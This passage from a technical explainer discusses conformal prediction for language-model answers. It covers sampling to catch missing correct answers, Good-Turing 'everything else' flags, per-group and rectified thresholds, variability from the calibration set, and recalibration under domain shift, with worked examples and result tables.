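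MMLU has four options per question, so a user could have avoided this gap by adding the options that no sample chose. With the frequency score and a threshold of 1, every prediction set would then have contained all four options, giving 100% coverage but no information about which option was correct.

Adding a "none of these" entry to the frequency score wouldn't help either. Its frequency is always 0, so its score is always 1, and the user would see it on every question or on none. To be useful, the entry needs a score that is lower on questions where the correct answer is more likely to be missing.

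### Sampling for longer

Some correct answers are missing from the samples only because the model rarely gives them. If the model gives the correct answer 5% of the time, 10 samples will miss it 60% of the time, but 50 samples will miss it only 8% of the time. If it gives the correct answer 1% of the time, 50 samples will miss it 61% of the time, and 500 will miss it less than 1% of the time.

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, calibrated how long to keep sampling. Their procedure draws one response at a time and adds it to a set unless its estimated quality is too low or it is too similar to a response already there. Sampling stops when a measure of confidence in the whole set is high enough, or after a fixed maximum number of samples.

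The user has to choose three thresholds together: the quality limit, the similarity limit and the stopping point. For each combination on a list, a statistical test on the labelled questions checks whether too many sets contain no acceptable response. A correction for running many tests limits the chance of accepting any bad combination. If the user tolerates a share ε of misses, then with high probability over the choice of labelled questions, at least a share 1 − ε of new sets contain an acceptable response.

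If too many sample sets lack an acceptable response even at the maximum number of samples, no combination of settings can pass. Quach and colleagues then either reject the task or return a trivial answer, such as all possible labels in a classification task. This at least makes the failure visible, whereas a frequency threshold of 1 hides it. Their method uses response probabilities, so a black-box model would need another measure of quality in their place.

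Mouzouni found that stopping rules didn't save samples on easy questions. A rule that certifies the model's most frequent answer with 95% confidence can't stop before the 53rd sample, even if all the samples agree. A rule without that certification used about ten samples per question, the same as the fixed number it would replace.

### Estimating the probability of unseen answers

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) use a flag that varies with the question. They add an "everything else" label to the candidates to represent all unsampled answers. To score it, they estimate the *missing mass*, the probability that the next sample would be a new answer.

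The estimate comes from the Good-Turing method, which divides the number of answers seen exactly once by the number of samples. In the earlier Canberra example, one of the three answers appeared only once in ten samples, so the estimate is 1/10. The reasoning resembles the proof of conformal coverage. If we drew an eleventh sample, all eleven would be exchangeable, so the chance that the last one differed from all the others would equal the average share of the eleven that differ from all the others. Good-Turing approximates this share with the ten samples already drawn.

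A sampled answer scores 1 minus its estimated probability, and the "everything else" flag scores 2 minus the estimated missing mass, so the flag ranks behind the sampled answers. At a threshold of 1.4, the flag appears only on questions with an estimated missing mass of at least 0.6. When all the sampled answers to a question agree, the estimated missing mass is 0 and the question's flag comes last, whereas in Mouzouni's method it comes first.

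The method, called CPQ, also decides how many samples to draw. It estimates how much one more sample would reduce the missing mass as

$$\frac{2N_2}{t^2},$$

where $N_2$ is the number of answers seen exactly twice in t samples. With ten samples and one such answer, the expected reduction is 2 percentage points. Sampling stops when the estimate is below a cutoff, which Noorani and colleagues choose to meet an average budget.

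They compared CPQ with Conformal Language Modeling and a later variant, SCOPE-Gen, on three sets of 250 to 300 questions. They added the "everything else" label to both older methods and gave CPQ the same average number of samples. In the table, coverage counts the flag as a success:

| Task | Target | Conformal Language Modeling: coverage | Flagged | SCOPE-Gen: coverage | Flagged | CPQ: coverage | Flagged |
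|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes | 60% | 58% | 40% | 68% | 38% | 61% | 7% |
| GSM8K | 95% | 93% | 70% | 93% | 61% | 95% | 16% |
| Dates | 70% | 68% | 32% | 78% | 51% | 71% | 25% |

CPQ needed far fewer flags on the first two tasks. The comparison somewhat favours CPQ, since the older methods were not designed to keep flags rare.

A more basic weakness of Good-Turing is that it estimates whether the model would produce a new answer, not whether the correct answer is missing. If a model gives the same wrong answer 50 times, its estimated missing mass is 0. Noorani and colleagues derive their score by assuming that the model's answers follow the true distribution. Whether this assumption holds affects the number of flags but not coverage.

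The Good-Turing estimate can also be rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound by McAllester and Ortiz on its error. At 95% confidence, the bound is 74 percentage points with 50 samples, and reducing it to 10 points would take about 2,600 samples. This is a worst-case bound, so typical errors should be much smaller.

Azizi tested how well several signals detect that the correct answer is missing, on 29 combinations of model and dataset with 50 samples per question and a 90% target. The AUC here is for telling questions with a missing answer from the others:

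| Signal | AUC | Flagged | Flags that were right | Covered or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | 0.780 | 45.9% | 56.9% | 92.4% |
| Disagreement within versions | 0.696 | 50.6% | 48.1% | 91.8% |
| Good-Turing | 0.550 | 87.8% | 37.1% | 98.9% |
| CPQ's calibration step | – | 84.8% | 38.4% | 98.7% |

Good-Turing was barely better than chance, and CPQ's calibration step flagged 85% of the sets. The contrast with CPQ's 16% on GSM8K is probably due to the different questions. Wrong answers to arithmetic problems tend to vary, so many appear only once, while a model that is wrong about an obscure fact may give the same wrong answer every time. Azizi also used a fixed number of samples, so the test leaves out CPQ's rule for when to stop sampling.

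Even the trained detector flags more questions than it needs to. Judging by the figures, about a third of the questions had no correct answer among the samples, so a perfect detector could have reached the 90% target by flagging roughly 23% of all questions. Azizi recommends reporting ordinary coverage, coverage with flags and the flag rate together, because coverage with flags can be high simply because the system flags nearly everything.

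It is also possible to predict the problem before sampling. Azizi trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether the correct answer would appear, then calibrated only on questions that the classifier accepted. If a share ρ of the accepted questions still have no correct answer among the samples, coverage on accepted questions lies between

$$1-\alpha-\rho \quad\text{and}\quad 1-\rho.$$

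In practice, coverage averaged 74% on the accepted questions and 65% overall, still far below 90%. The classifier's AUC averaged only 0.67, so it accepted many questions that the model could not answer.

Different models often failed to produce a correct answer to the same questions. In pairs of the three smaller models, either both models produced a correct answer or neither did on 81% of questions, compared with 50% to 53% if their results were unrelated. Adding samples from a second model of similar size would therefore recover fewer of the missing answers than you would expect from its accuracy alone.

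## What an average guarantee leaves uncovered

The coverage guarantee is an average over questions, so 90% coverage allows 99% on one half of the questions and 81% on the other. Coverage can be far lower for small groups. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions have 95% coverage overall but 0% for patients under 25, which is possible if those patients make up no more than 5% of the total.

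### One overconfident subject

Suppose a user asks a model true-or-false questions, half about history and half about law. In both subjects, a fifth of the questions are easy, and the model's preferred answer is right on 95% of those and 80% of the rest. Its confidence matches these rates in history, but in law it is 99% on the easy questions and 96% on the rest. The confidences in "true" and "false" add up to 1, so too much confidence in one answer leaves too little for the other.

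With 1 minus the confidence as the score, the correct answers score as follows:

| Correct answer | Share of questions | Score in history | Score in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer, easy question | 19% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Preferred answer, hard question | 64% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Other answer, hard question | 16% | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Other answer, easy question | 1% | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The user calibrates on a very large mixture of both subjects with a 90% target. A threshold of 0.20 covers only 83% of the correct answers, so the user takes the next score up, 0.80, which covers 91%. Coverage is 99% in history and 83% in law. Most history sets contain both "true" and "false", while every law set contains a single answer.

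Coverage still depends only on the order of the scores. Overconfidence in law leaves the order of the law answers unchanged, but it changes how they rank against history answers. An answer with a 20% chance of being correct scores 0.80 in history and 0.96 in law. If the model exaggerated its confidence in history in the same way, both subjects would have 99% coverage, just as they would with accurate confidence.

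The overconfident subject doesn't always have lower coverage. With a 40% target, the threshold would be 0.04, which would cover 83% of the correct answers in law and none in history.

Accurate confidence scores wouldn't guarantee equal coverage across subjects either. If law questions were harder than history questions, a larger share of the correct answers in law would get low confidence, and a threshold shared by both subjects would exclude more of them.

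### Coverage for every single question

Coverage is the same on every question if the distribution of the correct answer's score does not depend on the question. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* proves this for questions drawn independently. If there are also no tied scores, the condition is necessary for equal coverage at every error level and calibration set size.

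This condition is very demanding for factual questions. Each question has a fixed correct answer, and if the score involves no randomness, that answer has a fixed score. The condition then requires the correct answers to all questions to have the same score. If wrong answers also had clearly different scores, the score alone would identify the correct answer, and a prediction set would hardly be needed.

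Without further assumptions, no method can usefully guarantee even the weaker goal of *at least* 90% coverage on each question. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a method with this guarantee for every possible distribution must include each candidate answer, right or wrong, at least 90% of the time. With four options, the average set would have at least 3.6 answers, no smaller than with a random score.

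The argument is short:

1. Pick any question x and any candidate answer y, however absurd.
2. Imagine a second world that is the same as ours, except that with a tiny probability ε the question drawn is x and its correct answer is y.
3. In that world y is the correct answer to x, so the method must include y in the set for x at least 90% of the time.
4. The method sees only n labelled questions. The chance that any of them reveals which world it is in is at most nε.
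5. In our world, the method must therefore also include y at least 90% − nε of the time. Since ε can be as small as we like, this means at least 90%.

The theorem assumes that no single question has a positive probability of coming up, which is close to true of free text. If the same few questions recurred, the user could collect labels for each.

Barber and colleagues considered a compromise that guarantees 95% coverage for every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. A user can achieve this by asking for 99.5% coverage on average, because even if all the misses fell in one such subgroup, its miss rate would be at most 0.5%/10%, or 5%. They prove that no method with this guarantee does much better than this crude solution.

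### A threshold for each group

A user can get a guarantee for each of a few groups chosen in advance, such as school subjects, by running split conformal prediction separately in each one, which gives each group its own threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that each group then has at least the target coverage, because questions that are exchangeable overall are still exchangeable within a group.

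Separate thresholds also remove the effect of miscalibration that differs only between groups. In the example, the threshold for history stays at 0.80 and the one for law becomes 0.96. Each subject then gets the sets it would get if the model's confidence in law were accurate.

Calibrating each group separately takes more labelled data, because each group needs at least 9 labelled questions for a 90% target. The user must also know which group each new question belongs to.

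Ties can also enlarge the prediction sets more when each subject has its own threshold. In the example, the shared threshold gave 91% coverage, just above the 90% target. With separate thresholds, coverage in each subject jumps from 83% to 99% as the threshold passes the tied score, because 16% of the correct answers share that score. Meeting the target then means covering 99%, and the average set grows from 1.4 answers to 1.8. Breaking the ties at random within each subject would give exactly 90% coverage in both, with an average of 1.35 answers.

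### Adjusting the scores

If the groups are unknown or too small, a user can try to make the scores comparable across questions. *Rectifying Conformity Scores for Better Conditional Coverage* uses part of the labelled data to estimate, for each question, the threshold that similar questions would need. It then divides each score by its question's estimate and runs ordinary split conformal prediction on the remaining labelled data. In the example, the estimates would ideally be 0.80 for history and 0.96 for law. Dividing by them turns both scores into 1, so a single threshold of 1 gives 99% coverage in each subject.

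Average coverage holds even if the estimates are poor, because the user fixes them before looking at the second part of the data. Poor estimates only make coverage less uniform.

Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, applied this to long answers. They split each answer into separate claims and removed the claims whose uncertainty was above a threshold. Coverage here means that every remaining claim is correct, according to labels from GPT-4o. They predicted the right strictness from a numerical representation of the prompt, without telling the method which category the prompt came from. These are the results for Gemma-3 12B with an 80% target, averaged over 100 random splits:

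| Category | One threshold | Adjusted scores | Threshold per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Events | 74.0% | 77.7% | 79.4% |
| Biographies | 75.4% | 79.8% | 79.7% |
| Landmarks | 79.8% | 79.3% | 80.5% |
| Books | 86.1% | 81.0% | 80.8% |
| Inventions | 86.1% | 80.1% | 79.3% |
| Cities | 86.1% | 81.4% | 81.0% |
| Movies | 87.7% | 80.0% | 80.2% |
| Average | 80.0% | 80.1% | 80.1% |

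Average coverage barely changed, while the typical distance from the target fell from 6.5 points to 0.9. The adjusted method removed more claims about artworks and fewer about inventions than the single threshold did. It kept an average of 4.8 claims per answer, compared with 4.6 for the single threshold, so the improvement didn't come from deleting more overall. Both methods removed roughly four out of five claims. Coverage within a category varied more from split to split after the adjustment, probably because the estimates depend on the split.

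Ye and colleagues let the threshold vary with a question's difficulty, which they estimated from a separate model's ratings of the sampled answers. They tested this on GSM8K with Llama-3-8B and a 95% target, and divided the questions into five groups by difficulty:

| Method | Average coverage | Worst group | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.73 |
| Varying threshold, shortened sets | 94.8% | 88.5% | 2.35 |
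| Varying threshold, full sets | 95.2% | 88.8% | 4.59 |
| Top-rated answer only | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.00 |

The varying threshold clearly helped the worst group, but most of the reduction in set size came from a separate step that cuts off each set after its best-rated answer. That step can also discard correct answers. On TriviaQA with an 80% target, the shortened sets had 76.2% coverage, while the full sets had 80.1%. In the last row, returning just the top-rated answer did nearly as well for the worst group, with far smaller sets, so this benchmark was too easy to show much need for conformal sets.

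### Lucky and unlucky calibration sets

The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, but a user normally has only one. If the questions in that set happen to be easy, the threshold comes out too low, and every later prediction set uses it.

For independent questions and scores without ties, the size of this effect follows from the order of the scores alone. Replace each score by the share of correct answers in the whole population that score at or below it. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores were. The coverage that the user actually gets is the share at the threshold, which is the k-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. This has a known distribution,

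$$\text{realised coverage} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k),$$

with an average of k/(n + 1). As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, the usual guarantee controls only this average, while the lower tail shows how often a user gets an unlucky calibration set.

With 50 labelled questions and a 90% target, k is 46. Realised coverage is below 85% when at least 46 of the 50 random numbers are below 0.85, which happens about 11% of the time. More labelled questions make this much rarer:

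| Labelled questions | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 5.5% |
| 500 | 1.3 points | under 0.1% |

A user who divides 500 labelled questions into ten groups of 50 and sets a separate threshold for each group has about a 70% chance that at least one group's coverage is below 85%.

A higher threshold can protect against an unlucky calibration sample. With 50 calibration questions, realised coverage falls below 90% about 43% of the time. Setting the threshold at the 49th smallest score instead of the 46th reduces this to 3%, but it also raises average coverage to 96% and makes the prediction sets larger.

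Ties don't increase the risk of low coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with ties, the Beta distribution is a lower bound, so the chance of coverage falling below any given level is at most what the formula gives. They note that this result requires the questions to be independent, not merely exchangeable.

### When new questions differ from the labelled ones

Everything so far assumes that the labelled and new questions are exchangeable. When coverage differs between subjects, a change in the mix of questions can lower overall coverage. If users of the history-and-law system start asking about law 90% of the time, coverage falls from 91% to 84.6%, even though coverage within each subject stays the same. Likewise, Gemma with the single threshold from the eight categories would have had 65.1% coverage instead of 80% if users had asked only about artworks.

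Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, tested this more widely. They tested 16 open models with a 90% coverage target, calibrating on one MMLU subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Every model had coverage well below 90% on some pairs, and several fell short of the target on more than half of them.

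Changing the model can harm coverage as much as changing the questions, as Doula and Mühlhäuser found with mismatched precision and temperature. A provider's update could have a similar effect, and a black-box user might not be told about it.

### Looking only at some of the sets

Coverage can also be lower than expected among the sets a user acts on. Someone might act only when a set contains a single answer, as the cascade of Dou and colleagues does. In the history-and-law example, 60% of the sets contain one answer, and only 85% of those are correct. The remaining sets contain both answers and so always include the correct one, which raises average coverage to 91%.

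If overall coverage is at least 90% and the user looks at a share s of the sets, at most 10%/s of those sets can be misses. For s = 60%, the limit is 16.7%, close to the 15% in the example. For s = 10%, the limit is 100%, so all of those sets could be misses.

If the selection rule is fixed in advance and uses only a question and the model's output for it, the user can apply the same rule to the labelled questions and calibrate on those that pass. Such a rule could be "confidence in the top answer is above 90%", but not "the set contains one answer", which depends on the threshold and therefore on all the labelled questions.

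Filtering only the labelled questions causes the opposite mismatch. Wang and colleagues keep calibration questions for which the model never sampled a correct answer, because removing them would change the calibration distribution.

### Reweighting and recalibration

When only the mix of questions has changed, the user can give more weight to labelled questions that resemble the new ones, a method Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each labelled question's weight, r(x), is how many times more common such a question is now than in the calibration set. The user weights the new question in the same way and assigns it an infinite score. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total.

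If law goes from 50% to 90% of the questions, each law question gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each history question 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.96 and coverage from 84.6% to 99.1%. It overshoots the target because of ties. Unequal weights also make the calibration set less informative. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2},$$

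which is about 305 here for 500 labelled questions divided equally between the subjects.

Reweighting needs no labels for the new questions, but the scores of correct answers to any given kind of question must be distributed as before, which rules out a changed model or outdated answers. The user must also know the weights, which are hard to estimate for free text. If a new question looks unlike anything in the calibration set, its own weight can exceed 10% of the total, and the prediction set then contains every answer.

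Lin and colleagues estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell old questions from new ones, using numerical representations of their text. They replace the new question's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, so that one odd question can't make the threshold infinite. Median coverage rose for all 16 models, with modestly larger sets, but coverage on some pairs still fell short of the target. The guaranteed coverage is the target minus a penalty for differences between the score distributions, which a user can't measure without labels.

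Recalibration is more dependable, and what it requires depends on what has changed:

| Change | What the user needs |
|---|---|
| New model version, prompt or sampling settings | The old labelled questions, run again in the new configuration |
| Correct answers have changed | New labels for the old questions |
| New kinds of question | New questions with labels |

After a model update, the old labels can be reused, so recalibrating requires only computation, unless the labelled questions were in the new model's training data.

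A user who isn't sure whether anything has changed can label some recent questions and calculate the fraction of sets that contain the correct answer. With 100 questions, this estimate of coverage has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 90% to 80% but not one from 90% to 88%.
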